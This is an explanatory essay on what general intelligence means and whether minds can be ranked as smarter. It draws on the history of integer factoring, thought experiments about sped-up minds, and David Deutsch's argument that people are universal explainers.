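# General intelligence as breadth of understanding or as efficiency at tasks, and what "smarter than a human" can mean

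## The two questions and the terms they need

General intelligence is all-round mental ability, as opposed to skill at one kind of work. Psychologists have tried for more than a century to measure it in people, and some technology companies now say that they are close to building it in machines, or have already done so. People still disagree about what the phrase means. A pocket calculator illustrates the difficulty. It can divide one eight-digit number by another faster than a person can copy out the question, yet most people would hesitate to call it smarter than they are. One person might say that it can only do sums, another that it has no idea what the sums are for, and a third that it never had to learn anything. These reasons imply different views of what intelligence is.

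People who hesitate also mix up two questions, what general intelligence is and whether anyone can compare amounts of it. The second question covers both whether "smarter" has a definite meaning for any two minds and whether "how much smarter" does. People confuse the two questions when they argue that a machine works a thousand times faster than a person and so must be a thousand times as smart. That argument assumes both that intelligence is speed and that a ratio between speeds gives the same ratio between intelligences. Someone could accept that speed is a large part of intelligence and still deny that doubling the speed doubles the intelligence.

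*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's division of scientific concepts to intelligence. Some concepts only put things into classes (intelligent or not intelligent), comparative concepts put them in order (more intelligent than), and quantitative concepts assign them numbers, as an IQ score does. Knowing the order is not enough to assign the numbers. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias made this complaint about an argument that placed minds along a single axis. Everyone may accept the order of the points, but that does not settle whether Einstein is 20% smarter than the commenter, three times as smart or ten times as smart. Any of these answers could be right on some scale. Comparing machines with people raises a further problem, because "human-level" needs a particular human to refer to. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues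 that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point.

### Four answers to what general intelligence is

One answer is that intelligence is the capacity to understand. A child who asks why the moon changes shape can come to understand why from a demonstration with a lamp and an orange. A printed table of the moon's phases may be more accurate than anything she could work out, but it contains nothing like her understanding. The physicist David Deutsch holds a strong version of this view. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that people could understand whatever any other thinking being could, given enough speed and memory. But Chen, discussing a dictionary definition of intelligence that relies on the word "understanding", points out that scientists have not settled what either term means.

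Other writers emphasize breadth, the range of different tasks, goals or environments in which a system succeeds. A country doctor who sets a wrist in the morning and recognises depression in the afternoon has more breadth than a surgeon who removes cataracts superbly but does nothing else. Chen's examples of narrow machines are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of chess and Go but cannot solve any problem outside those games. Breadth alone is probably not enough, since a system that did everything badly would not seem intelligent, so *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for both versatility and proficiency. That leaves a trade-off which Chen calls the narrow and general dilemma: is a system that is superb at one kind of problem more intelligent than one that is decent at fifty?

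The calculator wins outright in only one respect, its speed at a given task. If two friends check the same restaurant bill and one finds the mistake in five seconds while the other takes a minute, we naturally call the quick one sharp. A system can save other things besides time, so a wider term is useful. Task efficiency means how little time, computation or other resource a system uses to do one specified task. It is easy to measure. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 equations and concedes that the definition would be simple and exact, but rejects it as too far from what people ordinarily mean. Chen also notes that some slime moulds find the shortest path through a maze, and that nobody would rank them above people even if they found it faster. Speed still matters to anyone with work to finish. Ben Goertzel, who worked on general AI long before companies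 took up the idea, has tried GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it did nothing he couldn't do on his own but did it faster, and that he gets more done with it.

The last candidate is learning efficiency, which means how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to acquire a new skill. Suppose two people start work in the same stockroom. One follows the system after a single explanation and the other needs three weeks, but by the end of the month both do the job equally well. A manager who inspected only their finished work would find no difference, though their colleagues would probably say there is one. The AI researcher François Chollet built his definition of intelligence on this idea, which he calls "skill-acquisition efficiency". Joscha Bach, another early researcher on general AI, appeals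 to it when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, instead of the entire internet. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition based on learning has a practical advantage because it comes with its own measure, the speed of adapting to new tasks, whereas one based on doing things seems to require a test of everything there is to do.

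These answers can rank the same people differently. Suppose three people are visiting Lisbon. One has memorised 300 sentences from a phrasebook and can ask the way to the chemist's in one second. Another became fluent years ago, after six years of effort. She can haggle with a landlord and follow the jokes at a wedding, but she has to search for the word "chemist" and takes three seconds to ask. The third arrived yesterday with no Portuguese, having learned four other languages in about eight months each. If the task is asking for the chemist's, the phrasebook user is three times as fast as the fluent speaker. If what counts is the number of situations each can handle today, the fluent speaker is far ahead. The newcomer can't yet order a coffee, but he is the most efficient learner of the three if Portuguese takes him the usual eight months. Capacity to understand may not separate them, since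 all three might eventually be able to follow anything said in Portuguese.

Suppose the phrasebook grew from 300 sentences to 30,000. Its owner would get through many more conversations, and a listener would find it hard to tell whether the owner knew the language or was using stored sentences. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's similar worry about AI, that a developer can give a system skill with enough training data, and that this skill need not imply any general capacity to reason.

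### What a system can do and what it does

Arguments about minds and machines depend heavily on the word "can", which has at least three senses. A system may be able to do something in principle, meaning that nothing about how it works rules it out. It may be able to do it with the time and memory available. Or it may do it now, when asked.

Deutsch's own example of the gap is the travelling salesman problem. A salesman has to visit a number of cities and come home by the shortest route. The crudest method is to list every possible round trip, add up the distances and keep the shortest. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 round trips, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers up to that one. Ten cities give 181,440 trips. A person who checked one a minute without sleeping would finish in 126 days; a computer that checked a billion a second would need about a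 fifth of a millisecond. At twenty cities the same computer needs nearly two years. At thirty it needs about 140 trillion years, some ten thousand times the present age of the universe. The method has not changed between ten cities and thirty, and in principle both the computer and the sleepless person can solve the larger problem with it. In practice neither can. (Cleverer methods deal with thirty cities quickly, so the figures say something about this method and nothing about the problem as such.)

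What a person does now is a separate question. Deutsch mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but, Deutsch says, never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Deutsch sees nothing in Hall's brain that prevents it. Circumstances forced some of Deutsch's relatives to migrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Hall can't speak Mandarin today, but he very likely could given a few free years, and if Deutsch is right, he can in principle.

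What a machine "does now" depends on how much of the software around it a tester counts as part of it. In a test, this software is called the harness, and it supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests.

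People often argue at cross purposes because they switch between these senses. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, written before the current generation of AI models, Deutsch wrote that a generally intelligent machine must be possible, because some program can in principle emulate any physical process. He also wrote that the field trying to build one had made no progress in six decades. These claims are compatible because only the first is about what is possible in principle. His claim about people is also about what is possible in principle. He treats limits of speed and memory as gaps that technology can fill, so they don't count against what a person can understand. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a human brain so easily. If he is right, this affects what people will manage to understand in practice, but it may not affect Deutsch's claim about what they could understand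 in principle.

### Names for kinds of machine

Narrow AI, such as a chess program, performs well only in a small, fixed range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, although definitions differ in important ways. A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all domains of interest. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text, usually by having it predict the next word of a passage. This training also equips it for many other tasks, such as answering questions and writing computer code. GPT-6 Astra is one of the systems that grew out of this method.

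Musser separates how general a system is from how well it performs. Treating narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as three points on one scale combines the two. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Generality may also be a matter of degree. "Levels of AGI", a well-known scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for this and proposed five levels instead, based on the breadth of tasks that a system has mastered.

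Because these terms are so loose, claims that AGI has arrived are hard to check. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society observes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival years earlier, to when machines began to have language.

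### One word in several disciplines

"Intelligence" is used loosely partly because different disciplines define it. Chen reviews six definitions with quite different origins. The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence, so far as anyone can measure it, is what intelligence tests test. A group of computer scientists around David Silver treats it as success in maximising reward, a signal that marks an outcome as good. Chen also mentions the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that genuine intelligence requires a body, which would rule out most present AI systems without any testing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes it as surprising that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychology literature, which has had a definition of the term all along.

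Survey evidence does not fit well with the idea that each discipline has its own concept of intelligence. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields which of ten criteria mattered to their use of the word "intelligence". They received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. About 86% chose generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations, and about 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. Only 23% chose having a body. Speed was not among the ten options. The choices did not differ significantly between research areas, but some areas, including philosophy, supplied few respondents, and most of the sample worked in universities.

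Ticking the same word on a list is a fairly weak form of agreement, however. Two researchers can both tick "adaptability" and then measure different things, one by counting the new tasks a system completes and the other by counting the attempts it needs to complete them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that three prominent accounts of AGI measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. "Levels of AGI" grades performance and breadth, *A Definition of AGI* compares a system's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult, and Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns.

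## Factoring integers: what speed at one task shows

Factoring is a good test of the idea that speed at a task amounts to intelligence, because computers are far faster at it than people. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply together to give it. For example, the prime factors of 15 are 3 and 5. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this difficulty, because anyone who can factor the large number in an RSA key can read the messages it protects.

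### Two ways to factor 8051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest around 1960 that allowed five minutes to factor 8051. The obvious method is trial division, dividing by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one goes in exactly. There is no need to try primes above 89, because two factors of 90 or more would multiply to at least 8100. The first prime that works is 83, the twenty-third on the list, and the other factor is 97.

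Pomerance was sure he could do these divisions in time. But he suspected there was a cleverer solution, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The cleverer solution is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since *a*² − *b*² equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7.

A pupil who does the 23 divisions in one minute instead of four is following the same procedure faster. Another pupil who notices the 8100 has found a better procedure, and she may finish first even if she is slow at division. We couldn't tell from their times alone which pupil had done which.

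Which method is better can also depend on the number. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat turned the trick into a general method, which takes each square above the number in turn and checks whether subtracting the number from it leaves another square. This method factors 8051 on the first attempt but needs 1,254 attempts to factor 8049, which is 3 × 2683. Trial division factors 8049 on its second attempt.

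The economist William Stanley Jevons underestimated what a good method could do. Numericana quotes his challenge to say which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. Trial division would require testing roughly 8,700 primes to reach the smaller factor, 89,681. Fermat's method, which was over two centuries old when Jevons wrote, takes 56 steps, which a patient person could do by hand in an afternoon.

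### From Cole's Sundays to today's records

In October 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk in New York about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. Mathematicians already knew it was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. As Eric Temple Bell later told the story, Cole worked out the number on a blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same answer and sat down without having spoken. According to Bell, Cole said the work had taken him "three years of Sundays".

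Cole can't simply have tried one candidate after another. Any factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, which rules out most numbers, but the smaller factor is still the 1,445,580th number of that form. Testing one a minute for eight hours every Sunday, he would have needed about 58 years to reach it, so he must have found ways to rule out many more. A laptop can test the whole list in a fraction of a second. With better methods, computers can quickly factor much larger numbers than Cole's, which has 21 digits. Stamm-Wilbrandt, a programmer who has timed such calculations, lists one second for a desktop computer to factor a 59-digit number.

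The better methods grew out of Fermat's. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found a way to make progress when none of the differences is a square. Pomerance illustrates it with 2041. Subtracting 2041 from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51 gives 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is 50,400². So 50,400² and (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² leave the same remainder when divided by 2041, which means 2041 divides their difference exactly. In such cases, the difference between the unsquared numbers, here 50,400 and 46 × 47 × 49 × 51, often shares a factor with 2041. In this example the shared factor is 13, and 2041 is 13 × 157.

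When the number is large, almost all of these differences are useless, so suitable ones are hard to find. In 1981 Pomerance realised that he could find them quickly by going through a long list and dividing each small prime out of its multiples, instead of testing every entry separately. This became the quadratic sieve. In 1970 mathematicians could barely factor hard numbers of 20 digits; by 1990 the record for the quadratic sieve was 116 digits. In 1996 a newer method, the number field sieve, factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have needed.

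Computers were also improving over this period, so faster hardware could explain some of this progress. A calculation from July 2026 helps to separate the effect of hardware from that of better methods. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* used modern graphics chips (GPUs) to factor a 155-digit number, apparently the largest ever factored with the quadratic sieve. Another team had factored the same number 27 years earlier, on 1999 hardware, using a newer method called the number field sieve.

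### Why faster hardware adds so few digits

Trial division takes up to about √*n* steps to factor a number *n*. A computer that runs a thousand times faster can therefore handle numbers a million times larger, which means six more digits. The number field sieve does much better. Its running time is roughly proportional to

exp(1.92 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. (Mathematicians have good reasons to believe this estimate but have not proved it.) The logarithm of *n* grows in step with the number of digits. The formula takes its cube root, so the exponent grows slowly, but anything in an exponent has a large effect on the total. At 250 digits the exponent is about 54.9 and at 260 it is about 55.8, and this small difference multiplies the work by 2.6.

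Actual records fit this fairly well. According to Loria, a computing laboratory in Nancy, the longest stage of factoring a 240-digit number in 2019 took 800 core-years, the work of 800 processor cores for one year. Loria gives 2,450 core-years for the same stage with a 250-digit number, about three times as much work for ten more digits.

By the same formula, if a computer can factor a 250-digit number in a given time, one twice as fast could factor a number of about 257 digits in that time. A computer a thousand times as fast could reach about 328 digits, and one a million times as fast about 420. RSA keys in current use should have at least 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits.

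The 250-digit number, RSA-250, came from a set of public challenges. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) puts the calculation at 2,700 core-years, on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit number in about two weeks, using some 4,900 GPU-days, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Later that month Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits (896 binary digits). Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that this took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs.

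Both men used the number field sieve, so neither record threatens the keys that people use now. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a 2,048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as Lu's number. A much faster method would threaten those keys. In November 2026 rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the rumours partly to a blog comment that its author later struck through. The paper Anthropic published that month had nothing to do with RSA, and neither company has announced such a method.

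### From factoring faster to being smarter

Someone might now argue as follows:

1. Computers factor large numbers faster than people do.
2. People have to think in order to factor large numbers.
3. If people have to think to do something, then whatever does it faster is smarter than they are.
4. So computers are smarter than people.

People usually leave out the third step, but without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

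Computers do factor faster than people, at least when the people work unaided; a person with a laptop factors as fast as the laptop. It is only partly true that people have to think. Finding Kraitchik's method took a great deal of thought, and noticing that 8051 is close to 8100 takes some. Trial division mainly takes patience and careful long division, and a clerk could do it all afternoon while thinking about something else.

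The missing premise is the weakest. Suppose a shopkeeper has to sort a jar of coins. She has to pay attention to identify each coin and put it on the right pile. A tray with holes of different sizes sorts the jar in a few seconds, because the smaller coins fall through, but nobody would conclude that the tray was smarter than the shopkeeper. People have to think to sort coins, but that doesn't show that every way of sorting them requires thought. In the same way, a computer that works through millions of divisions needn't be thinking as Cole was on his Sundays.

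This reply could rule out too much. If a machine that worked differently from a person never counted as thinking, no machine could be intelligent unless it copied the human brain. We need only the weaker claim that speed at one task doesn't by itself show which abilities produced it. To find out, we would have to see what else the system can do.

Another common reply is that the credit belongs to Fermat, Kraitchik, Pomerance and the programmers, since the computer only carries out their instructions. This seems right about most factoring programs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because hardly anyone would deserve credit for arithmetic if using someone else's method ruled it out. A girl who learns long division at school seems to differ from the program because she can do other things with what she has learned. Unlike the program, she can tell whether a problem calls for division,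 and she will realise she has made a mistake if she works out that each of six friends owes £400 for a pizza.

Some of the credit for the speed of the 2026 factoring records seems to belong to AI systems. According to Root.cz, Lu had help from Devin, Cognition's AI coding agents, in writing and tuning the GPU code, and he says that the cost of the main stage fell about tenfold compared with the best public results. Weis used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. That adaptation is better evidence of Claude's capability than the factors are, because it involved working out how a large program fits together and changing it to suit different hardware. The finished program would run just as fast if a person had written it. Neither project produced a new way to factor, and Rzeczpospolita reports that Weis himself said the experiment did not significantly speed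 up the algorithm itself.

### People who factor in their heads

Some people have reportedly factored large numbers in their heads. Zerah Colburn, born in Vermont in 1804, toured as a child with his father, who charged the public to see him calculate. Someone in London is said to have asked him to factor 4,294,967,297, and he correctly answered 641 and 6,700,417. As an adult he became a preacher and then taught languages, and his gift faded.

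Someone could have told the boy the factors, since Leonhard Euler had published them 80 years earlier, and the boy's father had a financial interest in impressing the audience. A more famous case is even harder to assess. In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks described autistic twins who couldn't reliably add or subtract but who, he said, exchanged six-digit primes for fun, and later much longer ones, some with twenty digits. Sacks wrote that he had checked the shorter numbers in a book that listed primes of up to ten digits. The psychologist Makoto Yamaguchi later questioned whether one could exist. Such a book would have to list about 455 million primes. Sacks also had no way to check the twenty-digit numbers.

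Controlled tests are better evidence. In 1990 the psychologists Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor reported on a young autistic man with almost no speech who could recognise primes and factor numbers faster than a mathematically trained comparison subject. The numbers were much smaller than those in the stories about Sacks's twins, but one well-documented case is enough to show that a person can be exceptionally quick at this kind of task without being even average at most others.

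Such people make it harder to dismiss the computer simply because it is narrow. It would be odd to say that the young man showed no intelligence when he factored a number. It seems better to say that he was very good at one thing, and we can say the same of the computer. But we wouldn't normally call him smarter than the comparison subject without adding "at factoring", so we should add those words when we talk about the computer too. He was also broader than a factoring program, because he could recognise a face and find his way around a building without anyone writing a new program for each task.

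### Minds run a thousand times faster

Speeding up a whole mind might make more of a difference than speeding up one task. In a 1993 essay on superhuman machines, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. Most people would probably say no. The dog might learn smells much faster, but it would get no closer to understanding why 8051 isn't prime.

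In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) admits that he has no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gives the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson expects nearly everyone to call this AI superintelligent, whatever their definition.

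Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, answered by imagining a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, but who ran a thousand times faster. Davis expects that this man would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Yet he doesn't think Einstein was a thousand times as intelligent as this man, and suspects that the two might have had similar IQs. He concludes that speed has little to do with what made Einstein exceptional, and that nobody can be confident how much more a sped-up Einstein would have discovered after general relativity.

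Einstein's career gives Davis some support. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons points out in *Einstein-Years* that Einstein spent his last decades looking for a unified theory and made no useful progress. At a thousand times the speed, thirty years of this work would take eleven days. With more time at that speed, he might have found something, or he might have continued in the same direction for centuries. New Savanna, a blog that collected Davis's comments, compares this to robots that dig for diamonds a thousand times faster than human miners. The robots would be extremely valuable where there are diamonds, but elsewhere they would only move more earth.

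Steven Pinker, Aaronson's opponent in the debate, objects that searching a thousand times faster hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson replies that his example already includes Einstein's talent for finding short cuts, and that the speed is added to that talent. He also says the example could be a whole community of scientists and writers who run a thousand times faster, disagree with one another and follow different leads. 4gravitons finds this version more convincing, because a century of work by many physicists produced what a century of Einstein alone would not have.

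Davis is unimpressed even by the idea of all human history running a thousand times faster, since the same things would happen, just sooner. That seems too dismissive. People waiting for penicillin would have cared a great deal whether it arrived in a thousand years or in one. But he is right that speed multiplies whatever a mind would have produced anyway, and how much that is depends on the mind.

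### When more speed changes what is possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also vastly better at thinking, perhaps as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. He adds a third kind, made up of many smaller minds working together. Aaronson's Einstein is an example of the first kind. Vinge's dog shows why quality matters too, since no amount of speed would give a dog the mental abilities of a person.

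Breadth of understanding and efficiency at tasks may be hard to separate in practice. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* estimates that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person on existing hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, and the estimate allows a thousand transistor operations for each firing. It covers how fast a humanlike mind could run if someone knew how to build one, but not how well that mind would think. The page treats improvements in the quality of thinking as a further advantage.

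One way to judge what extra speed would achieve is to ask what the slower system would do with unlimited time. If it would never succeed, as a dog would never understand relativity, speeding it up achieves nothing. If it would eventually succeed, speed brings the same result sooner. Sometimes that is only a convenience, as when a computer factors 8051 in a microsecond instead of a second.

At other times, a result is useful only if it comes soon enough. Around the time of the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating by hand how the weather over part of Europe would change in six hours. His answer was badly wrong, but even an accurate one would have come too late to be a forecast. A modern computer finishes a much larger calculation before the weather arrives. Similarly, a spy who breaks a code in an afternoon may learn where the army is going tomorrow, which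 would probably not be worth knowing if breaking the code took fifty years.

Speed also helps less when thinking is only part of the work. Suppose a research project takes a year, with ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for an experiment. If the researchers thought a thousand times faster, the thinking would take about seven hours, but the experiment would still take two months, so the whole project would go about six times faster. Aaronson accepts that his sped-up Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to run his experiments, and that the wait would feel excruciatingly long.

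Bostrom argues that a speed superintelligence could eventually build a quality superintelligence by doing the necessary research. The history of factoring makes this somewhat plausible. People took about 350 years to get from Fermat's method to the number field sieve. A community of equally able mathematicians who worked a thousand times faster, and never had to wait for better computers, might have done it in about four months. A computer running trial division for those four months would not have come up with a sieve, however many more divisors it tried.

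## The argument that people can understand anything that can be understood

David Deutsch would agree that Vinge's dog would never understand relativity, however fast its mind ran, but he denies that any machine or alien could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He argued for this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon and in his conversation with Patel. A machine might think far faster than a person and remember far more, but if Deutsch is right, it could never have an idea that people couldn't understand.

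### What counts as an explanation

Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean an account of what exists, how it behaves and why. He calls an explanation good when it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he compares two accounts of winter. In an ancient Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the earth cold each year out of grief while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. In the modern account, the earth's axis is tilted, so each half of the planet leans towards the sun for part of the year and away from it for the rest. Both accounts fit the fact that winter comes every year, but a storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or her grief with anger, and the myth would fit just as well. Changing the tilt would make the modern account get the seasons wrong. The tilt also implies that Australia has its winter in July, which the myth gave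 the Greeks no reason to expect.

A prediction can be correct without explaining anything. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but never gave reasons. If it predicted that a new spaceship would explode, the engineers would still have to work out why and what to change.

Another of his examples is less convincing. In the Aeon essay he recalled seeing, thousands of times, a calendar year that began with 19. He wasn't surprised when a year began with 20, because he knew what the digits counted. He concluded that people can't get their knowledge by assuming that the future will be like the past. But a program that also had records of mileage counters rolling over from 1999 to 2000 could have predicted the change from past experience, so the example shows only that a narrow record of the past isn't enough.

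Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch argues that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They do this even when they seem only to be copying. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) describes someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. Anyone who wants to copy him has to guess what each action is for. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create this kind of understanding. In his essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he argues that apes don't think in this sense, because they pick up useful behaviour from one another without understanding its purpose.

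### From universal computers to universal people

A laptop can play chess and the timer in a washing machine can't, because the laptop can run any program, given enough time and memory. This property is called computational universality. Alan Turing described a universal machine in 1936, and he modelled it on a person working with pencil and paper. This gives us a reason to think that people are universal too. Anyone who can follow basic rules and write down the results could, with enough paper and patience, carry out the steps of any program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has appealed to Turing's machines to defend the idea that human intelligence is general.

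Deutsch's argument goes roughly like this:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. The human brain is computationally universal.
3. So another thinker's hardware can be better than a brain in only two ways that matter, by being faster or by having more memory.
4. People can use the other thinker's own technology to match its speed and memory.
5. People can create explanations, and apart from speed and memory nothing limits which ones they can create.
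6. So an AGI could understand nothing that people could not, and would be no more fundamentally intelligent than they are.

Deutsch calls people who have the unlimited ability in step 5 "universal explainers", and he calls the ability explanatory universality. When Patel asked about being "fundamentally" more intelligent, Deutsch took the phrase to mean being capable of kinds of thinking that people aren't capable of even in principle. He counted science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil as kinds of thinking. He accepts that people achieve different amounts, and says in the Oxford Martin School essay that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people.

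Someone might object that a brain could lack a special part, such as one for love or mathematical insight. Deutsch told Patel that any such part would be connected to the rest of the brain by ordinary nerve signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute the same signals and release the same chemicals, so a person born without the part could be fitted with the device and would then feel love like anyone else. This seems right if the part affects the rest of the mind only through the signals and chemicals it sends.

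The reasoning about hardware also applies to apes. Deutsch guesses that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, but we wouldn't conclude from this that apes can understand quantum mechanics. So when we say that people can understand something, we must mean that they could learn it without changes to their brains. An ape's brain might be universal hardware too, and Deutsch accepts that the important difference between people and apes is in the program. His argument therefore depends mostly on explanatory universality.

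### A brain with limited memory

Turing's machine has unlimited memory, and no brain does. The difference matters even for simple tasks. Suppose a machine reads a row of brackets one at a time and has to decide whether they all pair up properly. It can add one to a count for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. With three binary digits of memory, it can count from 0 to 7. If eight brackets open before any of them closes, it loses count, and more time won't help. A fourth digit would let it count to 15, but no finite number of digits is enough for every possible row.

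Strictly speaking, then, neither a brain nor a laptop is universal. But the bracket machine needs only more memory, not a new kind of part. Deutsch has this in mind when he says that the limits of our hardware are speed and memory. People make up for these limits with technology, and Deutsch points out that we have used it to help us think since the invention of writing and tallying.

Keeping notes isn't quite the same as having a better memory, though. Reading an encyclopaedia of 40 million words at 250 words a minute would take about 2,700 hours, and the reader would forget most of it along the way. Understanding also seems to require having several ideas in mind at once. A student can check a long proof line by line, agree with every line and still not see why the theorem is true. If an explanation had too many parts for anyone to think about together, people would in practice be as unable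 to understand it as if they lacked a special faculty.

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and they usually get around this by treating many things as one. An experienced chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees five separate pieces, and a physicist can use one symbol for an equation that would fill a page. It may be possible to break every explanation into pieces small enough for a human mind, but nobody has shown this, and it doesn't follow from anything Turing proved about computers.

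### Running a program without understanding it

Suppose aliens know physics that we don't. They write a program that answers questions about it, and a clerk runs the program with pencil and paper. She follows every instruction and eventually writes down the right answer. She has done all that a universal computer has to do, but she may not know what the question was. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with the example of a man who follows rules for arranging Chinese characters he can't read.

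A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of clerk, rules and paper understands, even if the clerk doesn't. That may be true, but Deutsch's argument requires that people themselves be able to understand. If the program were the complete mind of an alien physicist, any understanding of the new physics in the clerk's office would belong to the alien.

Deutsch could accept all this. He doesn't think that running a program is enough for understanding, and in his 2019 essay he says that no computer program so far has had any idea what it was doing or why. The clerk's case shows why he can't reach his conclusion from computational universality alone. He also has to show that she could come to understand the new physics herself if she stopped following instructions and started asking what they were for.

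She would also need a very long time. A laptop that carries out a billion steps a second completes about 86 trillion in a day, which would take the clerk 2.7 million years at one step a second. There are much worse cases in complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Cleverer methods can find the travelling salesman's shortest route through thirty cities without checking every route, but some problems have no such shortcut. Mathematicians have proved that the work of deciding who can win at chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. A task that people can do in principle may therefore take longer than anyone could ever spend on it.

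These limits apply to machines as well as to people, so they are no reason to think that an AGI could understand more than we can. People can also understand a problem without being able to solve every case of it. Deutsch made this point to Patel by imagining that the laws of physics included a function that no method could evaluate. Physicists would call it *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They could not make some predictions, but they could still understand the law.

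Experts also don't always know which problems are out of reach. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how quickly any method can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds, some tasks may take less time than almost everyone believed. The result about chess doesn't depend on that assumption.

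### Adding to a brain

Patel told Deutsch that he doubted anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed easily or without limit. Deutsch answered that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast.

People can't yet add memory or speed to their brains the way they can to a computer. In January 2024 the company Neuralink put a device with 1,024 electrodes into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, and he used it to move a cursor on a screen. But a brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the device added nothing to his memory. Even if brains catch up with machines one day, there could be a long period in which machines understand things that no living person has the speed or memory to follow.

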